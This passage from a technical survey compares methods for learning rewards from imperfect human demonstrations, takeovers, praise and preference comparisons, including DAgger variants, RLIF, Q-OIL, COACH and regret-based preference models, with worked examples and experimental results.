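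Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum-entropy and ranking methods can keep a constant error even when the limit from the first theorem is arbitrarily close to zero. For maximum entropy, they combine one nearly perfect demonstrator with many bad ones. If one doctor writes the right reply 99 times in 100 and nine others always write the wrong one, 90 per cent of the replies are wrong, and the method gives the wrong reply the higher reward. If the method assumes that the bad doctors are less rational, it takes more of them to outweigh the good one, but enough of them still can. In the feasible set, a low declared amount for the good doctor keeps the right reply at or near the top, however many bad doctors there are.

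The case against ranking methods is weaker. In the counterexample, the data rank one perfect demonstrator and two mediocre ones above a bad one, but don't compare the perfect demonstrator with the mediocre ones. The ranking method then gives all the reward to the action that the mediocre ones usually take. Adding the two missing comparisons would put the best action on top. The feasible-set method, meanwhile, is given that the perfect demonstrator has zero regret.

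### The grid-world and language-model tests

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In another, each knew only one portal, a different one each time, and none was good. In a similar test with a language model, five simulated demonstrators solved arithmetic problems by calling tools. Each could use only one of the five tools and wrote a placeholder for the others. The researchers trained a small language model to score solutions and measured how often it scored a perfect solution above one with a single wrong tool.

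| Test | Measure | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, improving demonstrators | Regret of ideal behaviour, from 1 to 20 demonstrators (lower is better) | 0.428 to 0.002 | 0.594 to 0.330 |
| Grid, one portal each | Regret of ideal behaviour, from 1 to 20 demonstrators (lower is better) | 0.389 to 0.043 | 0.564 to 0.550 |
| Arithmetic with tools | Share of perfect solutions preferred, average over 1 to 5 demonstrators (higher is better) | 0.702 | 0.323 |

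The second row is the most striking because 20 poor demonstrators together gave almost as good a result as a group that included an optimal one. Maximum entropy learned almost nothing from the same demonstrators, since 19 of the 20 did the wrong thing at every portal. In the arithmetic test, maximum entropy did worse than a model that rates every solution the same, to which Kim and colleagues assign a score of 0.5.

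However, the arithmetic comparison was not quite even. The feasible-set method used a baseline that wrote the placeholder for every tool, and this baseline directly indicated that placeholders were bad. Maximum entropy used only the demonstrations, in which most tool calls were placeholders. The test therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from the declared amounts and how much from the baseline.

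The mistakes also differed from one demonstrator to the next, and somebody always knew the right action. If every doctor writes B instead of A, the feasible set still contains reward functions that rank A first, provided the declared amounts are large enough. This is an advantage over maximum entropy, which would rule them out. But the selection step favours actions that the demonstrators take more often than the baseline does. If the baseline always writes C, this step gives all the reward to B and none to A.

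### Where the declared amounts would come from

The method depends on somebody knowing how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. If the assumed gap is too large, the learner can rule out very few reward functions, and if it is too small, the learner may discard the true one. Kim and colleagues set the assumed gap to 0.1 for every demonstrator in both tests, including the optimal one in the grid world, so the tests provide little evidence about either problem.

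They acknowledge that the amounts may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with large ones and lowering them gradually while monitoring performance on validation data. That requires some way to score performance, which is what the learner was supposed to infer. Exam results or patients' outcomes might give a rough idea of which doctors are better, but a declared amount has to be in the same units as the reward and measure how far a doctor falls short of the best possible reply, not of the best reply any of the doctors wrote.

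Stating how far a demonstrator falls short therefore requires a more demanding judgement than ranking does. To know that a doctor who always writes B falls short by a third of what is possible, somebody must already have seen A and judged it worth 50% more than B. A panel of specialists could do this, but the learner would then get directly from their verdict on A what it could not find out from the demonstrations.

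## Human takeovers: when people step in and what they then do

When a safety driver takes the wheel from a self-driving car, the decision to step in shows the car's developers that the driver thought the car was doing badly or was about to. The driving that follows is a short demonstration of how the driver would handle the car from that point, limited by their own skill. A driver may see at once that a car is heading for trouble and still brake too late and too hard.

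Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, describe the combined behaviour of robot and supervisor as

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = g\,\pi_h(a \mid s) + (1-g)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where $g$ is the probability that the person steps in, given what has just happened, $\pi_h$ is the person's policy once in control, and $\pi$ is the robot's policy. Learning methods differ mainly in whether they learn from $g$, from $\pi_h$ or from both.

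### Copying the correction

Researchers first used corrections to solve a problem with behavioural cloning. A clone learns only from situations that the expert got into, so one mistake may lead it into an unfamiliar situation where it makes more. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. Over 100 steps, it will spend about 37 off course on average, compared with 1 if it could recover immediately.

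Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). In each round, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. In some versions, a weighted coin toss decides at each step whether the expert's action or the learner's takes effect.

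Drivers find this awkward, because the car responds to only some of their steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore let the person decide when to take control and when to give it back. Their method, human-gated DAgger, copies only what the person does while in control. They tested it on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars. The resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. Ordinary DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that the test was too small for firm conclusions.

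They also found that the timing of takeovers was informative. They trained several networks together and recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever the driver took over. They used these records to set a level of disagreement above which a situation counted as risky. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times higher when the car started in situations above this threshold than in situations below it. But they used the threshold only to assess the finished policy. The policy learned nothing from the driver's decision to step in, or from the long stretches in which the driver left the car alone.

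### Treating the takeover as a penalty

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, do the reverse and learn from the timing. They argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a crash, copying the driver teaches the car to brake at the last moment, when it should have avoided the situation altogether. Their method gives the robot this reward:

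$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person takes over at step } t+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to minimise takeovers. The penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that makes a takeover certain 20 steps later has a value of $-0.99^{20} \approx -0.82$, so the car can learn to slow down well before the point where the driver braked. The person's actions go into the training data with a reward of 0, but the robot does not have to copy them.

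For their theory, Luo and colleagues separate how a person acts, $\pi_{\text{exp}}$, from the reference policy behind their judgement, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In their simulations, the person steps in with probability

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{exp}}) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a) + \delta \\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the robot's action, $a_{\text{exp}}$ is what the person would have done, and $\delta$ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the person objects. (This $\beta$ is not the rationality parameter.) If $\beta$ is above one half and the robot finds the best policy for the takeover reward, its shortfall from the best possible return $V^*$ is at most

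$$\min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how often the robot's actions differ from those of the two policies. The corresponding limit for DAgger has only $V^* - V^{\text{exp}}$ in place of the minimum. RLIF therefore has the advantage when people judge better than they act.

The theorem does not prove that RLIF always does better, because both results are upper limits and $\epsilon$ can be larger in RLIF's. Luo and colleagues also assume that the person would never interrupt their own policy. In the proof, an action more than $\delta$ worse than the reference policy's is likely to bring a takeover, so this assumption excludes anyone whose own actions are often that much worse. For example, the theorem does not cover a driver who brakes badly but would take over if the car braked the same way.

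The case for RLIF with weak experts therefore rests on experiments. Luo and colleagues trained programs of varying skill to act as the expert in three simulated tasks: rotating a pen in a robotic hand and making two kinds of legged robot move forward. Scores on the pen task are success rates. On the other two tasks, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Task | Expert's own level | Human-gated DAgger | RLIF, takeovers at random | RLIF, takeovers by the rule above |
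|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | About 90 | 73 | 43 | 88 |
| Pen | About 10 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
| Walker | About 110 | 54 | 107 | 109 |
| Walker | About 20 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
| Hopper | About 110 | 80 | 94 | 109 |
| Hopper | About 15 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

With the weak walker expert, random takeovers gave a score of 19 and well-timed ones gave 103, so most of the useful information was in the timing. But the simulated judge was excellent even when the simulated expert was poor. When Luo and colleagues replaced the judge's value function with one learned from a program at 10 per cent of the expert level, the score fell from 103 to 34. The learners also started with some demonstrations from strong programs, so RLIF's rise from 15 to 108 did not come from a weak expert's help alone.

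With a human operator, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After about 20 minutes of training, including resets, it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95 per cent success rate.

### When and how people intervened

Teegavarapu and colleagues checked such assumptions against human behaviour. Eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks: lifting an object, moving a can and fitting a square part. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 transitions (single steps of experience), about 40,000 of them under human control. To score the actions, the researchers trained a reference policy and value function for each task.

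According to the reference value function, the robot's action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. However, takeovers tended to come after the estimated value of the situation had levelled off or fallen for a period. A rule that compares the current value with the value several steps earlier caught 61 per cent of the takeovers set aside for testing, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on single bad actions. But only 17.5 per cent of the takeovers it predicted took place, compared with 11 per cent for the other rule and 8 per cent for random guesses, so slow progress explains only part of the timing. Participants were also supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may have encouraged the pattern.

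The corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps needed to finish after an action by the number needed after the best action. The average ratio was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations. Where the best action would lead to success in 10 steps, an average correction would lead to success in about 32. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections.

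These figures show a gap between judging and acting, but skill may not be the only reason. Participants moved the arm with a 3D mouse while watching two camera views, and they took over when the robot was already in trouble.

### Rewarding the correction but not the mistake

Q-OIL, a method that Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from these findings, treats corrections as hints about what to try. It gives the robot a small bonus $b$ for actions that the person took during a takeover, on top of the ordinary reward for completing the task. If a suggested action works badly, the robot can still learn from the task reward to do something else.

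Reinforcement learning passes rewards back to earlier actions. RLIF relies on this effect to spread its penalty, but the same effect makes a bonus harmful because the actions that led to the takeover also get credit. Suppose a person controls the robot for 20 steps and each step earns a bonus of 0.025. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses are worth about 0.45 just before the takeover, while completing the whole task is worth only 1. The robot would learn that getting stuck is valuable because help follows.

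Q-OIL avoids this with two critics, which are networks that estimate action values. The task critic $Q_{\text{task}}$ never sees the bonus, and the optimistic critic $Q_{\text{opt}}$ adds it only for the current step. Their training targets are

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a'), \qquad Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,I + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

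where $I$ is 1 if the person was in control and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next situation, and $a'$ is the robot's choice there. The robot chooses actions that score well with the optimistic critic. Since that critic takes all future value from the task critic, the robot's mistake before the takeover gets no share of the bonus. In a simple grid world, a version with one critic raised the value of every place the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck.

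When a task succeeds after a person rescues the robot, the robot's earlier actions can get credit for the success, which is the same problem a bonus can cause. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes TORL-VLA, a robot-learning method that prevents this.

| Part of the record | Human-gated DAgger | RLIF | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's last action before a takeover | Not used | −1 | Task reward |
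| The person's actions | Copied | 0 | Task reward plus bonus, with slight copying |
| The robot's other actions | Not used | 0 | Task reward |

In a test with four human supervisors and two simulated tasks, Q-OIL did better than the other methods. RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed, perhaps because occasional penalties give a robot little to learn from early in training. Unlike Q-OIL, RLIF also had no signal for completing the task.

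On a real robot arm, with one supervisor, Q-OIL learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Its success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than the other methods', and it needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a large pretrained model that controlled two arms, and compared it with the same method without the bonus.

| Two-arm task | Success without the bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Training steps under human control, without the bonus and with Q-OIL |
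|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25% and 18% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 24% and 11% |

The coffee result comes from only ten trials per method. In simulation, copying did about as well as Q-OIL when the corrections came from a perfect expert, and Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest expert.

Another option is to copy people closely only where they are consistent. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that operators hanging a decorative knot picked it up in much the same way each time but varied more in the steps that needed precision. Their method keeps the robot close to the average human action where people vary little and gives it more freedom elsewhere. It reached a 90 per cent success rate in at most half the time a leading method took.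 But people can also be consistent in what they fail to do, and this method would keep a learner close to the behaviour of the doctor who never asks about the swollen leg.

### Caution, impatience and a preferred route

RLIF works best if the decision to step in reflects only how good the robot's behaviour is. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision in a way that shows why it often reflects more than that:

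$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s, a_h) = \Phi\big(Q(s, a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s, a')] - c\big)$$

Here $a_h$ is what the person would do, $\hat\pi$ is what they expect the robot to do, $c$ is the effort of taking over, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. People therefore compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and that expectation may be wrong.

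Suppose two doctors supervise a chatbot and expect it to reassure the patient and close the conversation, which is worth 6. One doctor can use the question about the leg, so asking it is worth 8 for her. The other cannot, and would do the same as the chatbot, which is still worth 6. If the effort of taking over is 1, the first doctor steps in with probability $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$ and the second with probability $\Phi(-1) \approx 0.16$. They have the same values, so the timing of their takeovers is policy-derived by the fixed-values test.

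*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) comes close to running that test. In the experiment, 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone had the same goal and watched the same recording until they stepped in. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who knew that the robot often freed itself. The robot covered no more ground after a novice's help than it did alone, and some novices made it do worse. One of the five experienced operators also thought afterwards that the robot might have recovered "if I had been more patient".

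A robot's past performance also affects when people step in. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm placing coloured shapes in holes. The arm was set to succeed in 75 per cent of trials for some participants and 25 per cent for the others. People interrupted 10 per cent of the trials in which the better robot would have succeeded, but only 2 per cent of those in which the worse robot would have. They also let 11 per cent of the worse robot's failures pass, compared with 3 per cent of the better one's. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard. If so, a robot learning from takeovers would be penalised more often for correct actions as it improved.

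Caution has a similar effect. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) assumes that people step in when a robot leaves the region they believe is safe, even if it is in no danger. Unnecessary takeovers fell when the robots learned each supervisor's region and stayed inside it. This saves the supervisor's attention, but it means the robots are adapting to a mistaken belief about what is safe.

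Tesla users in the study *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) said they took over because they felt uncomfortable or did not trust the car. One, describing left turns through oncoming traffic, said "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out" how the car would handle them. Because the driver took over, nobody learned whether the car would have made the turn safely.

Some of this discomfort is still evidence of what drivers value. The car should learn to turn more gently if a driver would dislike the turn even knowing it was safe, but not if the dislike came only from wrongly predicting danger. The takeover looks the same in both cases, so developers may have to ask drivers why they took over. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), 17 commuters recorded their reasons, which included correcting the car's sensing errors and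 leaving the conditions it was designed for. The paper also recommends adapting the car to drivers' wishes.

People may also step in because they would do the task another way. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that participants' corrections often differed from what the robot finally learned to do, although both usually succeeded. For example, one might grasp an object from the left and the other from the right. The reference value function rated the robot's final choices at least as highly as the human corrections, but it also came from reinforcement learning, so it may favour the kind of solution such training finds.

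The researchers did not measure how many takeovers came from such differences. If a supervisor who prefers the left-hand grasp takes over whenever the robot reaches for the right, RLIF penalises a grasp that works. Human-gated DAgger copies the left-hand grasp. If its earlier demonstrations came from the right, a simple policy may average the two and reach for the middle. Q-OIL adds a small bonus for the left but lets the robot keep using the right.

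## Praise, blame and comparisons that depend on a policy

A supervisor who does not want to take over can praise or scold the learner instead. A rating of a single step reflects the rater's judgement of that step, but it also depends on how the rater expects the learner, or somebody else, to carry on. This is true even though the rater does no part of the task. Many people also use praise to point out the right action, and a learner that treats their praise as a measure of how good an action is can end up doing something nobody wanted.

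### The praise loop

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) describe a dog, Fido, whose owner wants it to walk along a path into the house. Suppose the path is four steps long, and the owner gives +1 for each step towards the house and 0 for each step back until Fido goes in.

If Fido treats praise as reward and has a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight in is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.4. Taking three steps and then pacing to and fro in front of the door for ever is worth about 6.2, because every second step earns another +1. When Fido is one step from the door, going in earns 1, while turning back to pace is worth

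$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This is more than 1 when $\gamma$ is above about 0.62, so a reward-maximiser that gives future reward that much weight never enters the house. If Fido instead takes each +1 as a sign that the step was right, Fido learns the whole route from the same praise.

An owner who expected a reward-maximiser could prevent the pacing by rewarding only the arrival, or by punishing steps back enough to cancel the praise. To find out whether people do this, Ho and colleagues showed 39 online participants 24 single moves, each by a different virtual dog, on a nine-tile grid with a path and a garden. Participants responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). A six-step circuit, up the path and back through the garden, earned an average of +1.20. The ratings of 36 participants contained at least one loop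 that a dog would gain by repeating, even when judged by the participants' own answers about which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would accept.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same data, found that only one participant gave feedback that suited a reward-maximiser. Most of the others either praised correct moves and scolded incorrect ones, or praised any step onto the path, even a step away from the house.

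People might not have noticed the problem, because no dog in this experiment could exploit the loop. In three further experiments, each with 180 people, participants therefore trained algorithms that learned from their feedback over ten simulated days. Four of the six algorithms treated the feedback as a reward to maximise, and the other two used it to infer which behaviour the teacher wanted. Participants taught all six to stay on the path, but they could reliably teach the full route only to the two that inferred what the teacher wanted. Participants did not reduce their praise when a learner started pacing. Among the four reward-maximising algorithms, those better at maximising reward were generally harder to teach.

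The task was not too hard for these algorithms, since all six learned the route in simulations from a teacher who rewarded arrival and punished wrong turns. Human participants kept giving a different kind of feedback, whether the learner appeared as a dog or as a four-year-old boy. People seem to interpret feedback in the same way when they receive it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that carries a message to work as well as a harmful one.

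### Praise as a label for the right action

A learner can take praise as evidence about which action is right and never add it up. Griffith and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2013 and called it policy shaping. As Zhang and colleagues present it, the learner estimates the probability that action $a$ is right in situation $s$ as

$$P(a \text{ is right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

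where $C$ is the chance that the rater labels an action correctly and $\Delta$ is the number of times the rater has called the action right minus the number of times they have called it wrong. With $C = 0.9$, one piece of praise gives a probability of 90 per cent and two give 99 per cent. The learner multiplies this by the probability it would have given the action from its own experience, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

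In the praise loop, the probability that stepping forward is right soon gets close to 100 per cent. Stepping back has received neither praise nor blame, so its probability stays at 50 per cent. If Fido has no other experience, it will step forward about two thirds of the time however often the owner praises it, because silence counts as no evidence. If silence counted as blame, the share would rise towards 100 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report that another group could change what trainers meant by silence by telling them how the learner would interpret it. The meaning of a rating is therefore partly a convention that developers can set in the instructions.

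This method also allows for some mistakes, but only random ones. If a rater believes the wrong action is right, each repeated label raises $\Delta$ and makes the learner more certain of the error. The label then reflects the rater's own policy almost as directly as a demonstration would. For example, a doctor who doesn't know why it matters whether a symptom affects one leg or both may mark that question wrong each time a chatbot asks it.

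### Praise for doing better than usual

Policy shaping assumes that an action gets the same label whatever the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog. They told participants that the dog was already bad, alright or good at reaching a goal without crossing some green tiles, and showed them what that meant. The dog behaved as described for two rounds of training. In the third, every dog took the same detour around the green tiles. The researchers compared participants' ratings of the first step of this detour, on a scale from −50 to 50.

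| How the dog had behaved before | What the detour was for this dog | Mean rating of the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green tiles | An improvement | +9.8 |
| Alright: took the detour | No change | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | A decline | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people's feedback resembles the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the learner's usual result. In the swollen ankle example, where answers A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, a learner that always writes C gets +2 for writing B, while one that always writes A gets −1 for it. A system that stored both numbers as the reward for B would have conflicting values, although the rater's opinion of B had not changed.

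The experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage of taking it again is zero, yet participants scolded this dog at least as much as the one that had got worse, though the difference was not significant. They may have been comparing the dog with the progress they expected from training.

An expert rater would also praise a beginner for a move that would be disappointing from a master, so this kind of dependence is not a sign of limited skill, and the fixed-values test does not count such praise as policy-derived. The rating depends on the learner's policy rather than the rater's, but a system that ignores the learner's policy will still infer the wrong reward.

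MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), for feedback of this kind. After each action, it changes the parameters $\theta$ of the learner's policy by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $f$ is the person's rating and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely and scolding makes it less likely. If the ratings equal the advantage, these changes on average increase the learner's return until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change would help. The advantage of a good action shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop giving praise. Participants in Ho and colleagues' experiments did reduce their praise as a dog improved. After seven days of perfect performance, the six-step circuit earned an average of only +0.19, which was not significantly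 different from zero, although correct steps along the path still received some praise.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each, with one of them as the trainer. They compared it with TAMER, an older method that predicts the rating each action will receive and picks the action with the highest prediction. In one test, a trainer had given a TAMER robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball. When the robot later stayed still correctly, a single reward was lower than the rating it had predicted, so its prediction for staying still fell and it drove off. In COACH, any positive rating strengthens the action it follows.

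That feature is a problem for feedback from the people who praised every step on the path. If stepping forward and stepping back both earn +1, COACH's updates cancel out on average and the learner can't tell which way to go. Policy shaping has the same problem, since it would label both steps as right. Neither method was designed for feedback on where the dog is, which is what the rater has given.

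### When the same ratings are safe as rewards

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) wanted an algorithm that would work whichever kind of feedback a trainer chose. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, they modified COACH so that every action gets credit for all the feedback that follows it, with later feedback counting for less. This amounts to maximising the feedback as if it were reward. They proved that the modified algorithm converges under three kinds of feedback: the true reward for each step, the advantage, and a label of 1 for the right action and 0 for any other.

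The result for labels seems to contradict the praise loop. The difference is that the proof adds up praise for ever. A learner that always acts correctly then earns

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$, while a learner that paces earns 1 only every second step, or about 5.3 in total. An owner could reproduce these conditions by continuing to praise Fido for staying in the house. If the praise stops at the door, as it did in Ho and colleagues' experiments, the proof does not apply and pacing pays better.

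Advantage feedback is safer because a learner's later advantages average zero if it follows its usual policy after an action. Advantages measure how far the learner departs from its own usual result, so adding the later ones to the total makes no difference on average, no matter when the praise stops. An owner who gave exact advantages would not create a loop that the dog could repeat to collect more praise, since the praise for stepping forward would disappear once the dog did it reliably.

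### Two models of a comparison

Comparisons between recordings of behaviour raise the same question about what comes next. The usual model is the Bradley–Terry formula, which T-REX also used. It compares the total reward in each of two equally long recordings, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. This total is called the partial return because a recording may stop before the task ends.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people usually judge recordings by regret, meaning how far each decision fell short of the best one available:

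$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1)\big), \qquad \text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_{t} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values of situations and actions if every later action is optimal. Each term in the sum is the negative of the optimal advantage.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. One recording shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first recording has no regret. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and now needs two more to get back. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first recording 98 per cent of the time, which is surely closer to what they would do.

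In 2022 Knox and several of the same colleagues compared the regret and partial-return models on a set of human preferences. The regret model gave a higher probability to the choices people had made, and a learner that used it needed fewer comparisons. They also proved that preferences based on regret can identify the reward function in some cases where preferences based on partial return cannot. They do not think regret describes all human judgement, but they think people rarely ignore where a recording starts, where it ends and how much luck was involved.

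The models make the same predictions when two recordings start in the same situation and run until the task is over, and chance does not affect the outcome. The rater then sees the whole result and has nothing to forecast. The choice of model therefore matters most for short clips and single messages.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret but a learner assumes they judge by partial return, the function it fits to their comparisons estimates the optimal advantage, which the learner then uses as a reward. Knox and colleagues found that this mistake often does little harm. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in every situation and negative for all other actions, so the learner gets the highest possible total, zero, by always taking the best action. This holds for any discount factor.

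The trouble comes from errors in the estimate. Adding the same constant to every value doesn't change the comparison between two equally long recordings, so the data do not determine the constant. On Fido's path, suppose the true reward is −1 for every step. The optimal advantage is then 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back. If the learned values are 1.5 too high, a step forward earns 1.5 and a step back earns −0.5. Each trip back and forth then earns 1, which recreates the praise loop even though no rater praised pacing. If all the values are too low, the learner will hurry to finish, even in a task that should continue indefinitely.

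Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated runs by comparing two ways of using the learned function. One treated it as a reward and planned ahead, while the other took the action with the highest value in each situation. Their results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, Knox and colleagues had correctly predicted the better method from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. Including recordings that continue uneventfully after the task has ended brought the highest value in each situation closer to zero but did not remove the problem.

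This gives another interpretation of how developers train chatbots with RLHF. The usual procedure maximises the score of each reply separately, even though a conversation has several turns. That is short-sighted if the scores are rewards. But if they are optimal advantages, the highest-scoring reply is also the best for the whole conversation, because the rater has already taken the later turns into account. The code is the same in both cases. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why a procedure with such doubtful assumptions has worked so well.

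A learned advantage is less useful when the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction where the left street leads to the depot in two steps and the right street in three, and every step gives a reward of −1. The optimal advantage is 0 for going left and −1 for going right. Then a barrier closes the left street, so a robot that tries to go left stays where it is. A robot that had learned the true reward could calculate that each failed attempt gives −1 and that the right street gives −3 in total, so it would turn right. A robot that uses the old advantages as rewards still gets 0 for trying to go left and −1 for going right, so it keeps trying to go left forever. A robot that always takes the action with the highest old advantage does the same.

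The raters' values have not changed. The advantage combined what they wanted with how the streets used to be connected, and the learner cannot separate the two from the numbers alone. Knox and colleagues say one reason for developers to learn a reward function is that it generalises better to such changes. Learning one is harder with their model, because the training method needs an estimate of the optimal advantage that is updated as the candidate reward function changes.

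### Who produced the behaviour

The regret model also assumes that good decisions follow the recorded action, even if the recorded person or program would have made poor ones. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that this assumption confuses a learner when its recordings come from sources of different ability.

Asking "one leg or both?" is worth 8 for the doctor who can use the reply and 5 for the doctor who can't, while reassuring the patient and closing the conversation is worth 6 for either. A rater who compares the results will therefore prefer that the first doctor ask and the second close. If the learner doesn't know which doctor produced which recording, the question will seem to help some patients and harm others for no reason. The learner may attribute the difference to chance and so learn a false account of how consultations work.

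Cho and colleagues attach a label to each recording that identifies the policy behind it. Their score for an action is

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the recording. The score in Knox and colleagues' model has $Q^*$ in place of $Q^{\pi}$. If the best possible value is 8, asking scores 0 for the doctor who can use the reply and −3 for the one who cannot, and closing scores −2. These scores match both of the rater's preferences. The optimal advantage of asking is 0 for both doctors, so it cannot explain why the rater ever preferred closing.

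Cho and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robot tasks, using a mix of recordings from policies that succeeded 20 and 50 per cent of the time. With comparisons between all pairs of recordings, it reached an average success rate of 57 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for a method that first learned a reward function and 34 per cent for a similar method without the labels. When the researchers replaced the true policies with the assumption that each source would always have acted exactly as recorded, performance fell considerably on mixed data but only slightly on recordings of more uniform quality.

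A program generated the comparisons by estimating regret, and the method assumes that comparisons reflect regret. The tests therefore show that labels help if raters take the source's ability into account, but not that people do so. A rater who doesn't know who made a clip can hardly adjust for that person's skill, and may fill in the missing information some other way.

### Whose next moves the rater imagines

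A chess player is comparing two moves for a learning program. One is a sacrifice that wins by force with perfect play. The other is a quiet move that keeps a small edge. Count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The rater cannot find the winning continuation reliably and, playing on from the sacrifice, would win 30 per cent of the time and lose 70 per cent. By that standard the sacrifice is worth

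$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4$$

and the rater prefers the quiet move, which is worth 0.2. For simplicity, suppose the quiet move is worth 0.2 whoever plays on.

| Who plays on after the sacrifice | Wins | Losses | Value of the sacrifice | Better than the quiet move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect player | 100% | 0% | +1.0 | Yes |
| The rater | 30% | 70% | −0.4 | No |
| The program early in training | 10% | 90% | −0.8 | No |
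| The program later in training | 80% | 20% | +0.6 | Yes |

The regret model of comparisons assumes the first row, so a learner that uses it will conclude the sacrifice is a mistake even for a perfect player. COACH assumes that ratings follow the learner's own ability, so the rating would be −0.8 early in training and +0.6 later. The rater's preference for the quiet move is good advice for the beginner program but becomes bad advice once it can win from the sacrifice more than 60 per cent of the time.

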